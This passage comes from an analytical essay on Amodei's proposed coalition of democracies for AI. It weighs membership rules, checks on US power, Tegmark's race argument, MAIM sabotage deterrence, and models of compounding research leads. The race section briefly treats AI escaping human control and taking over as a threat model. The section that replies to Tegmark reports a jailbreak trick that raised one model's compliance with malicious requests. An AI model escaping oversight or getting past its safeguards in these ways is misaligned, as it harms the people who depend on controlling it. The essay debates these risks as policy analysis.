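The biggest change is in what a country must do to join. In 2024 it had to support the coalition's campaign for democracy, whereas in 2026 it has to meet standards for its own use of AI. The new requirement is easier to check, and a government could meet it without taking sides on other issues. The Decoder, a technology news site, saw Cold War logic in the new plan, with like-minded democracies walling themselves off from autocracies. That description fits the rules on chips better than the rules on membership,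 which in principle would let even China join if it first gave up the AI surveillance that Amodei considers central to its system of government.

The full coalition probably couldn't be ready in time. In the same essay, Amodei expects powerful AI if the scaling laws hold for only another year or two. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, more than three years after Eisenhower's speech, and it didn't have to coordinate drug approvals or responses to unemployment. The few governments that control chipmaking could agree on export rules much sooner, and they might well have to do so before the rest of the coalition is ready.

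### Who gets in

Amodei doesn't say who would admit members to the coalition, how members would vote or how they could expel one another. In practice, much would depend on who controls the scarce parts of the supply chain. The United States has the most power, with about 75% of the world's AI compute, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). The Netherlands and Taiwan also have some, through ASML and TSMC. India, Brazil and South Africa are large democracies with no comparable control over the chip supply, and they would mostly have to accept terms set by others.

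Amodei writes about "democracies", which readers can easily take to mean the West. The South African professor Steven Boykey Sidley wrote a November 2024 column for Daily Maverick under the same title as Amodei's essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He describes the plan as using AI to make "the West stronger and scarier than its enemies", an idea he found "almost convincing". He doesn't discuss whether South Africa, also a democracy, would belong to the coalition.

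States that aren't democracies pose a different problem. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranked non-democratic countries with large data centres third among the possible abusers of AI. He warned that their governments could seize data centres in their territory and use the AI for their own ends. He thought this was a smaller danger than China and acknowledged that such data centres might help democracies compete, but he urged caution about building very large ones there. Five months later he proposed a coalition that would admit less aligned states and let all its members share chips freely. A government could meet the coalition's standards, receive the chips and then break its promises. The coalition could reduce this risk by giving new members access to models first and chips later, but Amodei doesn't propose this.

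A treaty could replace the judgement about who is a democracy with a test of each country's AI regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would certify national rules for frontier AI. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The proposal is based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. This test would be more predictable than one based on political alignment, and harder for Washington to bend in favour of its friends. But a test of safety rules alone would miss the abuse that worries Amodei most, because an autocracy could regulate AI developers strictly while using their products to watch its citizens.

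Coalitions have often formed without regard to political systems. *The Coalition*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, lists several examples. They include the Allies of the Second World War, who put aside the conflict between capitalism and communism, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan. These examples suggest that a common enemy can matter more than common values. Amodei sees autocracies themselves as part of the danger, which makes it harder to include them. If the main danger were AI that escapes human control, the United States and China would have much more reason to work together.

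### What would restrain the United States

Amodei describes a lead shared by democracies, but even in Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028, most of the companies holding it are American. The other democracies in the coalition would therefore need some assurance about how the United States will use its power.

Amodei takes seriously the danger that democracies could abuse AI. It could let elected leaders, as well as autocrats, act without the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and he noted that safeguards in some democracies are already eroding. He argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that "would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

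Under this rule, mass surveillance of a country's own people and mass propaganda against them are "bright red lines". Amodei is less absolute about autonomous weapons and AI that plans military strategy, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. His main fear about these systems is that one person or a handful could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests giving branches of government other than the executive a direct role in overseeing them.

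In June 2026, Amodei turned these limits into proposals for American law. Courts or a legal review panel might hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, and Congress would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the country. Congress would also stop government agencies from buying Americans' personal data from companies to analyse in bulk. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to advice from AI at least as capable as the government's.

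Congress would have to pass these laws, and a later Congress could repeal them. The coalition plan adds little protection, because Amodei promises every member "full authority over its own affairs" while also requiring it to reject AI-powered repression. He doesn't say what happens if the United States breaks that requirement, and the coalition could punish it far less credibly than a small member. Other members could threaten to expel it, but they would lose access to most of the coalition's compute. The Dutch government could withhold chipmaking machines and the Taiwanese government could withhold chips, but either move would cost their own companies a lot of money, and Taiwan also relies on American military support.

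Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon shows that a supplier that insists on limits can lose the government as a customer. This suggests that company policies are a poor substitute for law, though a single dispute doesn't prove that the government would abuse powerful AI. Some critics of Amodei's January essay also argued that Anthropic is not a neutral guardian, pointing to its $200 million Pentagon contract, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

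Amodei worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, so he recommends checks on both. His example of a check on companies is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the firm to its mission. Allied governments would have no say in such a trust, even if their hospitals and armed forces came to depend on the company's models.

### What allies would gain and pay

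Allies stand to gain access to the best chips and models and protection from hostile AI, but they would lose trade and depend more on the United States. In the RAND study *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, Giambertoni (2026) describes the European Union's doubts about that dependence as "neither irrational nor hostile" and as a legitimate response to an increasingly unequal relationship.

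Giambertoni considers limits on the Dutch company ASML's sales to China necessary, but points out that they put pressure on the revenue that pays for its research. Europe would be giving up income partly to protect an American lead. The United States could eventually lose out too, because ASML's research leads to better chips for American AI companies. A fair coalition might compensate ASML or share the loss, but Amodei's plan doesn't provide for either.

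The United States hasn't always waited for its allies to agree. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the chip controls of October 2022 as "sweeping, unilateral, extraterritorial". "Extraterritorial" means that the rules apply outside American territory, including to foreign companies that use American technology. A coalition could give allies more influence over such decisions, but the United States would have to give up some of its freedom to act alone.

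Some countries might prefer to build their own frontier AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, whose contributors include a former principal scientific adviser to the Indian government, proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers". It argues that these countries could produce frontier models together, and that doing so is essential to their sovereignty and democratic values. Its supporters want many of the things Amodei wants, but they don't trust the United States to provide them. The partnership would need many chips, so it could still depend on American suppliers at first.

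The US government's American AI Export Program is narrower than Amodei's coalition. A White House official announced the program's details at a summit in India in 2026. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, it would connect leading AI companies in partner countries to American technology, arrange finance, and send advisers through the Peace Corps to help partners use AI in public services. These terms would appeal to a country that wants to adopt AI quickly. But partners would be mainly customers, and Amodei argues that AI is too important for governments to treat as a matter of trade policy.

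Common safety rules may be hard to negotiate as well. In the January 2025 article that questioned the entente, Arena Magazine said Europe was in some ways the "most potent adversary of American technology" because of its regulations. If American officials share that view, they will resist the joint standards Amodei wants, even with some of their closest allies.

### Democracies, autocracies and aggressors

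Another criticism is that the plan sorts countries by the wrong criterion. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei's January 2026 essay, accuses him of a childlike belief that democracies are good and autocracies are bad. It argues that autocracy describes how a government treats its own people, and that other countries should ask instead whether that government is aggressive abroad. It considers the United States more dangerous than China by that measure, citing the Vietnam War, the wars after 2001 and the American seizure of Venezuela's president.

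The distinction is a good one, because an autocracy can be cautious abroad and a democracy can start wars. Amodei partly concedes it when he says that the Chinese people would be the most likely victims of Chinese AI. But the article's evidence doesn't justify calling China far more trustworthy. The article doesn't discuss Taiwan, which Amodei names alongside Ukraine as a democracy under attack, though the attacks on Taiwan are by hackers. Past conduct may also be a poor guide to what either China or the United States would do with a decisive military advantage, so the argument for caution applies to both.

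Amodei has suggested a standard based on conduct. He wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, and would treat some large-scale surveillance, propaganda and offensive uses of autonomous weapons as crimes against humanity. The standard would apply to the United States as much as to China. In the same passage, however, he raises the possibility that autocracy itself will become unacceptable once powerful AI exists. A Chinese leader could agree to the taboo and stay in power, but could hardly agree that autocracy is unacceptable.

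Current Affairs also objects to the word "entente", because the alliances that preceded the First World War helped turn a local crisis into a general one. It argues that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country arms for defence, its rival sees a threat and arms in response, and both end up less safe. His June plan strengthens this objection by adding mutual defence and joint production of AI-powered drones. Amodei could reply that China will build such weapons anyway. Even so, Beijing would have good reason to see a threat in a coalition that denies it chips, arms its neighbours and hopes its system of government will eventually disappear.

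## The case that a lead would not bring security

Even if a coalition of democracies chose its members well, restrained Washington and kept advanced chips out of China, its citizens might be no safer. Some critics expect the winner to lose control of its own AI. Others expect rivals to attack before the lead becomes decisive, and a third group doubts that the best models give a country much extra power. The third objection is hard to combine with the other two, because people who fear that AI will escape control or provoke a war must think it extraordinarily powerful, while those who doubt its effect on national power tend to think it more ordinary.

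### A race that nobody wins

Max Tegmark published *The Hopium Wars* in October 2024, the same month as Amodei's plan for an entente. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. That is a slightly lower bar than Amodei's "powerful AI", but the argument applies to both. It has four premises:

1. If the West scales up quickly to gain a lead, China will almost certainly do the same.
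2. Both will then cut corners on safety in order to win.
3. AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it or give it goals that match humanity's.
4. AI that is smarter than people and outside their control will take over.

Tegmark concludes that the entente would start a "suicide race", in which both sides lose as soon as either reaches the goal, rather than an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser.

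The argument depends most on the claim that AGI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. Tegmark, whose research group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, says that most work on the problem has trained models not to say harmful things, rather than training them not to want harmful things. He expects the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, software tools and other programs, and he calls research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. He argues that a company with a working plan would have no good reason to hide it, because if the company lost the race, it would want the winner to be able to control its AI.

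Amodei accepts much of this. He expects AI of this kind within a few years and agrees that it could escape human control. In June 2026 he wrote that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far off, and that the most powerful systems might become like "weaponizable nuclear materials". Anthropic also accepts that a close race is bad for safety, because a rival just behind them would pressure companies to release models without prudent testing.

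Amodei disagrees with Tegmark about whether people will learn to control AI in time, and about whether American restraint would change what China does. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he saw no way to persuade rival governments to stop developing AI, because it is so valuable and a ban would be so hard to enforce.

In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay on pacing, Bauschard (2026) argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control but treating the same systems as a government's obedient tools when he discusses China. This isn't quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects will run the risk of losing control and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies militarily. But Amodei also says there that American companies are "carefully preventing" those risks, a claim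 Tegmark doubts.

How much the two men disagree about policy depends on how likely the builder of a powerful AI is to keep control of it. Call that chance q. Suppose, with invented scores, that a country values building powerful AI first and controlling it at 100, mutual restraint at 70, and a rival's controlled AI at 20. If the builder loses control, everyone gets 0. If both countries race, each has an even chance of finishing first, so each can expect 60q.

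| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 70 | 20q |
| **Country races** | 100q | 60q |

If q is above 70%, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice for each whatever the other does, even though both would do better by holding back together. If q is below 70%, each country prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic study, credits Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, with describing the AI contest as this second kind of game, a "trust dilemma". In a trust dilemma, the two countries need proof of each other's restraint more than they need a lead.

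Tegmark borrows a line from the film *WarGames*, "the only winning move is not to play". In the example, this is good advice for two countries that can trust each other, but a country acting alone scores higher by racing, because 60q is always more than 20q. Not racing would be better for that country only if a second racer cut the chance of control to less than a third of what it is with one. The answer also depends on the score given to a Chinese victory. A commenter on Tegmark's essay thought the underlying disagreement was whether loss of control is more likely and worse than permanent authoritarian rule.

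The best reply to Tegmark is that a lead can raise q by giving the leader the "buffer" Amodei wants for safety work. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take less care, reporting that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Those percentages measure how easily criminals could misuse a model, which is a different problem from a model that nobody controls. The reply also works only if the leader spends its extra time on safety rather than on pulling further ahead.

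Tegmark would prefer both countries to build "tool AI", which people can control and use to achieve specific goals. Each would set national safety standards, as it already does for medicines and aircraft, and let companies sell any tool that met them. AGI would have to wait until its makers could offer numerical guarantees like those for jet engines. He thinks the United States and China would adopt such standards out of self-interest, then align them and press other countries to follow.

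It would be hard to decide where to draw the line between tool AI and other AI, because a general model that a company could honestly sell as a programming tool can also help design its successor. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing avoids this difficulty by looking for particular dangers, but it would let the government block only a model's deployment. Tegmark wants the standards to cover development too. If the danger comes from AI doing research inside the laboratory, a model could cause harm before its maker applied to release it.

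### Why rivals might strike first

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take Anthropic's idea of a compounding lead seriously and ask how other states would respond. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers. They argue that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks). They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

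The deterrence is supposed to work like this:

1. A state begins to hand AI research over to AI, with thousands of systems designing their successors at machine speed.
2. Its rivals find out, through espionage or because they are watching its data centres.
3. They fear that much better AI would let that state develop weapons capable of defeating their nuclear forces. They also fear that it might lose control of the AI, which would endanger them too.
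4. They sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly tampering with its training, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally fire missiles at data centres or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.
5. Governments that foresee all this decide not to start.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that promises of good behaviour would do little to reassure other countries. It says that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American assurance that it would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. As evidence that leading companies are planning for AI to take over AI research, the paper quotes Amodei's remark that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage". Amodei wrote this to persuade the US government to restrict chips, but Chinese officials can also read it.

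Bauschard makes a similar point about Taiwan. A large US lead might make Beijing think its chance to act was running out. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

MAD worked because neither side could destroy the other's weapons in one blow. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for this. Suppose a first strike has a probability π of wiping out the enemy's arsenal, a failed strike brings retaliation that costs D, and the attempt itself costs I. Striking makes sense only if the prize is worth more than

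V* = [I + (1 − π) × D] / π.

If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with a 50% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 102. With a 1% chance, the prize must be worth more than 10,000. Submarines that the enemy can't find keep the chance of success (π) low, so nobody attacks.

In the paper's model of the AI race, this protection disappears because a country can't retaliate once its rival controls AGI. Waiting isn't safe either, because a country that waits still suffers the catastrophe if the leader loses control. Both sides therefore have a reason to move first.

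Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list further features of nuclear deterrence that AI seems to lack:

| What deterrence needs | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear trigger | A missile launch | Gradual progress with no obvious threshold |
| Warning | Governments can detect a launch in time to respond | Dangerous work may be hidden or look ordinary |
| A known attacker | Usually clear | AI could imitate another country's methods |
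| A reliable response | Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, or the project may restart |
| Control of the weapon | Warheads don't launch themselves | AI might act on its own |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by sabotaging a project before anyone has won, not through retaliation. The saboteur therefore doesn't need an arsenal that survives a first strike, and the threat can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from building a bomb. This answers the objection about second strikes, but deterrence then depends on whether governments can spot a dangerous project in time and stop it.

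### Whether governments could watch and disable AI projects

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the United States and China often couldn't tell how close the other was to superintelligence. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more and can't be photographed. DeepSeek's R1 reportedly surprised senior American policymakers. The United States could miss a Chinese breakthrough and fail to act. It could also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. Espionage also creates suspicion, because spies sent to monitor a rival's progress could steal its technology.

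Governments would also have trouble agreeing on what should trigger sabotage. Hendrycks proposes fully automated AI research as the trigger. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this trigger leaves almost no time to respond, and that a developer could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research, so ordinary commercial progress also leads toward automated research. Hendrycks and his colleagues want rivals to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because the rivals would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

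Sabotage may also only delay a project. A developer whose training run goes wrong can return to an earlier saved copy. According to MIRI, the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. The chips for a large AI project may also be spread across several sites with different operators. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's researcher had seen, which the researcher admits are a small sample, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other and slowed the work but never stopped it. If sabotage can't stop a project, a government that wants to deter one has to threaten something worse, which increases the danger of war.

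Hendrycks and Khoja think critics ask for too much precision. They point out that the United States has never said exactly how large a cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid to test the limit. They expect automated research to take months or years to reach superintelligence, long enough for others to notice. Data centres big enough for frontier training are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. Even if threats failed to stop a determined government, they would force it to spend money on protection and reveal its intentions.

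These replies make a stronger case that sabotage is possible than that it would keep the peace. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers made their projects resistant to hackers and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be much more dangerous. To keep deterrence stable, governments would have to deliberately leave their most valuable AI projects somewhat vulnerable to sabotage. I doubt that either the US or the Chinese government would find this easy to justify to its public.

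A saboteur would also have to be willing to attack a nuclear power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyber operations against Iran and North Korea. In each case, the saboteur was either already at war with its target or far stronger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research, particularly while many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. Wildeford and Delaney add that the Trump administration said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

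Anthropic's defenders could add that the 12-to-24-month lead the company hopes for is too small to make China desperate. Washington could also try to reassure Beijing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might credibly promise not to trample its adversaries even if it gained a decisive advantage. It concludes that such promises could work well while rivals are unsure about American power and intentions, but would be much harder to make believable if rivals were confident of both. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also prefers mutual restraint and assurance to threats of preventive war.

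This defence is weaker if Anthropic is right about compounding. A commenter defending MAIM on Wildeford and Delaney's article pointed out that rivals care about the capability gap, and that a short lag could become a large gap if automated research sped up progress. China has little reason to attack over a lead that will stay modest, but much more reason to attack early if the lead will keep growing.

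### From a better model to a stronger country

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise less by being first to invent general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computers, than by spreading them through their whole economies. This takes decades and depends on large numbers of competent engineers more than on a few brilliant ones. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States built the stronger economy because it used new machine tools across many industries. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips but never overtook the United States, which made wider use of computers.

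Ding has also written that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is better at developing new technologies than at spreading them. If so, Anthropic may be wrong to fear that China will adopt slightly weaker AI faster than the United States does. But the American advantage would then come more from the country's engineers and businesses than from having the best models a few months early.

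In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why AI might spread slowly. They distinguish between the invention of a method, the building of useful products, and the time people and organisations take to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their factories and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar path, though they explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

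In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND researcher Jackson (2026) measures success by the gains from AI minus the damage from accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson argues that, by this measure, a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it copes better when things go wrong.

Bauschard asks how a lead in AI would become military dominance. He agrees that the United States must keep up with China, but says "lead in AI" could refer to test scores, cyberattacks, robots, factories or the use of AI in government, and that different countries might be ahead in each. An American company could release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. Even a lasting lead in models wouldn't by itself produce drones. Someone would still have to obtain the minerals, build the factories, train the units and move the equipment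 to the war.

He would ask whether an advantage works outside a test, defeats the other side's countermeasures, and outlasts the next release. For example, if China could break into American weapons systems and the United States could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them, he would count that as a serious strategic advantage.

Amodei answers that powerful AI would be unlike earlier technologies. In June 2026 he imagined a country with 100 million AI "geniuses", with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and so on. He wrote that if a country without powerful AI, or even one with AI three years behind, faced such a rival, it could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

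The comparison assumes a good deal about production. The Marines had rifles, radios, ships and artillery because American factories made them in huge numbers. Ten million brilliant designers might improve a drone factory very quickly, but they would still need metal, electricity and machines, and China has more manufacturing capacity than the United States. Three years is also longer than the lead Anthropic thinks the United States might secure. Amodei could reply that a year's lead will matter much more when AI is doing most of the research, but then his comparison depends on a large acceleration that hasn't happened yet.

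Early leads in weapons haven't always brought dominance, either. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet in those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. This was partly because the United States had few bombs at first and its leaders were unwilling to start another war. But the bomb shows that a weapon can change the balance of power without first spreading through the economy, so Ding's history is a better guide to long-term economic strength than to what one decisive weapon could do.

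AI might also spread faster than electricity because it can help with its own adoption. Factory owners had to install new wiring to use electricity, but an AI agent can often use the software a company already has. But Anthropic concedes that "intelligence alone is not sufficient", which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the best model will decide the military balance.

### How quickly armed forces adopt AI

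Anthropic says that when a government's AI gains a new ability in autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms, the government can put that ability in the field "in weeks, not years". Its evidence is that China's armed forces are already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. This shows that they are interested and buy fairly quickly, but not how well the systems work in combat or how many units have them.

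Public evidence on the speed of adoption is limited because armed forces keep much of it secret. It suggests that they can adopt software quickly if the equipment is already in place. The Pentagon began Project Maven, which uses AI to pick out objects in drone footage, in April 2017, and American forces were using it against Islamic State by the end of that year. In Ukraine, both sides have repeatedly changed their drones and their software as the enemy learned to jam them. Such changes can take only weeks, but the other side often adapts almost as fast.

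New equipment takes longer. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it missed that target. Nuclear forces are the slowest to change. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), even modest modifications to American warheads typically take a decade. These delays limit what a leader in AI could quickly build, but they also mean that a country might need years to fix a weakness that a rival's AI found in its nuclear forces.

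The US military might also need to change important aspects of how it operates to exploit AI's potential. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion after studying how AI could affect four military contests, including hiding versus finding and cyber offence versus defence. Germany defeated France in 1940 even though French tanks were often as good as German ones. German commanders had learned to use their tanks together with aircraft and radios. A country with slightly worse AI could likewise win by using it better.

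Cyber operations fit Anthropic's claim best because the weapon is software, which its users can copy at once. A model that finds flaws and combines them into a working attack is useful as soon as it runs. Amodei says that Claude Mythos Preview proved "beyond doubt" that AI models now matter strategically. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared the model to an automatic Gatling gun facing people still sharpening their swords. The comparison shows one expert's alarm, but it is little evidence of what either country's hackers have achieved with AI.

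Defenders can use the same model to find flaws first, but someone then has to write a patch for each one, and every hospital, bank and power company has to install it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the WannaCry worm used two months later, and the worm still disrupted hospitals across Britain because many computers hadn't received the patch. A few months' lead therefore helps a defender only if its institutions install the patches before the follower has a comparable model.

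## Whether automated AI research widens a lead

A lead of a few months would matter much more if it kept growing. Anthropic expects it to grow because the country with the best AI can use that AI to build the next generation. But the country that is behind can also use AI in its research, and it can copy some of the leader's discoveries.

### Two countries on the same curve

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. One measure of progress is effective compute, the compute behind a model adjusted for better methods. If effective compute grows fourfold a year in both countries and the lag stays at seven months, the United States is ahead by a factor of 4^(7/12), or about 2.2. If automated research raises growth to sixteenfold a year in both, the same seven-month lag becomes a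 factor of 16^(7/12), or about 5.

The wider gap could matter a great deal to someone defending a computer network. But to gain a permanent advantage, the leader would have to do something decisive within those seven months.

AI progress has already sped up once. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests, rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The speedup came roughly when developers turned to reasoning models. If Chinese models had stayed seven months behind throughout, it would have widened the capability gap from about 5 points to about 9.

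### A lead that copying wears away

To get further ahead in time, the leader has to improve faster than the follower. Even then its lead may stop growing, because a follower that is further behind has more to copy. A simple model includes both effects. Let x be the natural logarithm of the leader's effective compute divided by the follower's, so that x is zero when they are level. Let gL and gF be the rates at which the leader and the follower grow through their own research, and let c be the rate at which the follower closes the gap by imitation. Then

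dx/dt = gL − gF − c·x.

The lead stops growing when copying cancels out the leader's faster research, at

x = (gL − gF) / c.

As an invented example, suppose the leader's research raises its effective compute eightfold a year (gL = ln 8), while the follower's own research raises it fourfold (gF = ln 4). Let c be 0.5 a year, so that copying alone would remove about 40% of x in a year. The lead settles at x = ln 2 / 0.5 = ln 4, where the leader has four times the follower's effective compute and gets no further ahead, even though its own research stays faster. At eightfold a year, the leader needs eight months to grow fourfold, so the follower is eight months behind.

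If the leader guards its secrets better and cuts c to 0.25, the lead eventually settles at x = ln 16, a ratio of 16 and a lag of 16 months. But the lag would take almost three years to rise from 8 months to 12, so a government that made copying harder would wait a long time for most of the benefit.

Automated research could change any of the three rates. In the table, "twice as fast" means research achieves in one year what used to take two, so eightfold annual growth becomes 64-fold.

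| Invented case | Leader's own growth per year | Follower's own growth per year | c | Final ratio | Final lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8x | 4x | 0.5 | 4 | 8 months |
| Copying half as fast | 8x | 4x | 0.25 | 16 | 16 months |
| Research twice as fast in both countries | 64x | 16x | 0.5 | 16 | 8 months |
| Research and copying both twice as fast | 64x | 16x | 1 | 4 | 4 months |
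| Research twice as fast in the leading country only | 64x | 4x | 0.5 | 256 | 16 months |

The fourth case is awkward for Anthropic's argument. An AI that is good at research is probably also good at working out a rival's method from a published paper or a few hints. If AI speeds up copying as much as discovery, the capability gap stays the same and the lag halves.

The lead settles in every one of these cases. For it to compound, being ahead has to widen the difference between the two growth rates. Suppose each unit of x adds b to that difference, so that

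dx/dt = gL − gF + (b − c)·x.

If b is smaller than c, the lead still settles, but at a higher level. With b at 0.25 in the first case, the ratio ends up at 16 instead of 4. If b is larger than c, the capability gap grows without limit. Anthropic's prediction therefore holds only if the leader gains more from being ahead than the follower gains from being behind.

### When software improves itself

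The main reason to expect a large b is that AI might improve AI software without needing new chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research group Forethought, considers what would happen if the amount of hardware stayed fixed once AI could do all AI research. Forethought thinks software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even then.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when that would happen. They start from a model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, which says, leaving out a constant, that

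g = R^λ / A^β.

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, g is its growth rate and R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

When people do the research, raising A doesn't add researchers, but once AI does it, more efficient software lets the same chips do more research. If R rises in proportion to A, then g is proportional to A^(λ − β), and progress accelerates when λ is larger than β. With invented values of λ = 1 and β = 0.5, successive doublings of efficiency take 12 months, then 8.5, then 6. If the values are swapped, they take 12 months, then 17, then 24, so progress keeps slowing even though no human is holding it back.

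Economists can estimate the ratio λ/β from history, because in steady growth it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples each year. They assume that research effort also triples, since the numbers of staff and chips have both grown about that fast. The ratio is then 1, on the boundary between acceleration and fizzling out. But they list estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 2.5x a year for frontier pretraining to 10x for all methods together. With the same growth in research effort, these would put the ratio between about 0.8 and 2.1, so the historical data can't settle whether progress would accelerate or fizzle out.

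### Experiments need chips

The assumption that research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency may be wrong, because experiments use compute too. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, and most of the rest for experiments. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but the same chips as before, they might wait a long time to run their experiments.

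Forethought replies that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments as well as training, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more experiments. This works if small experiments reveal what will work in a large model, but some evidence suggests that they often don't. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate that better pretraining methods improved compute efficiency by 2.5x a year at frontier scale but only 1.5x at small scale. The benefits of some of the most valuable improvements apparently become clear only in large models. Economists have also used changes in the relative price of researchers and compute to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

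A shortage of compute would slow both countries, but it could still help the one with more chips. Suppose, as another invented example, that staff and experiments matter equally, so that research effort R is the square root of staff times experiments. If two countries have the same number of researchers but one has ten times the chips, it can run ten times the experiments, and its research effort is √10, or about 3.2, times the other's. If AI then takes over the researchers' work, the leader also has ten times the staff, because AI researchers run on chips too, and its research effort is ten times the other's. Chips now determine both staff and experiments, so China loses the advantage it gets from its large number of scientists and engineers.

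This supports Anthropic's claim that more compute produces better algorithms, but the advantage need not keep growing. In Jones's model, if λ/β is 1 and neither country copies the other, a country with ten times the research effort eventually becomes ten times as efficient as the other, and the ratio then stays constant. It stops growing because the leader has used up more of the easy ideas and must spend its extra effort on harder ones. The ratio keeps growing only if the leader's effort keeps growing faster than the follower's, or if AI contributes enough to its own improvement to outweigh the rising difficulty.

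The leader's effort could keep growing faster through ordinary business. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly already happening at individual companies. This loop could enlarge an American lead even if automated research didn't, provided that Chinese companies couldn't also turn revenue into chips. But local opposition to data centres can break the loop in the United States, where it contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026.

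### More copies, more data and shorter cycles

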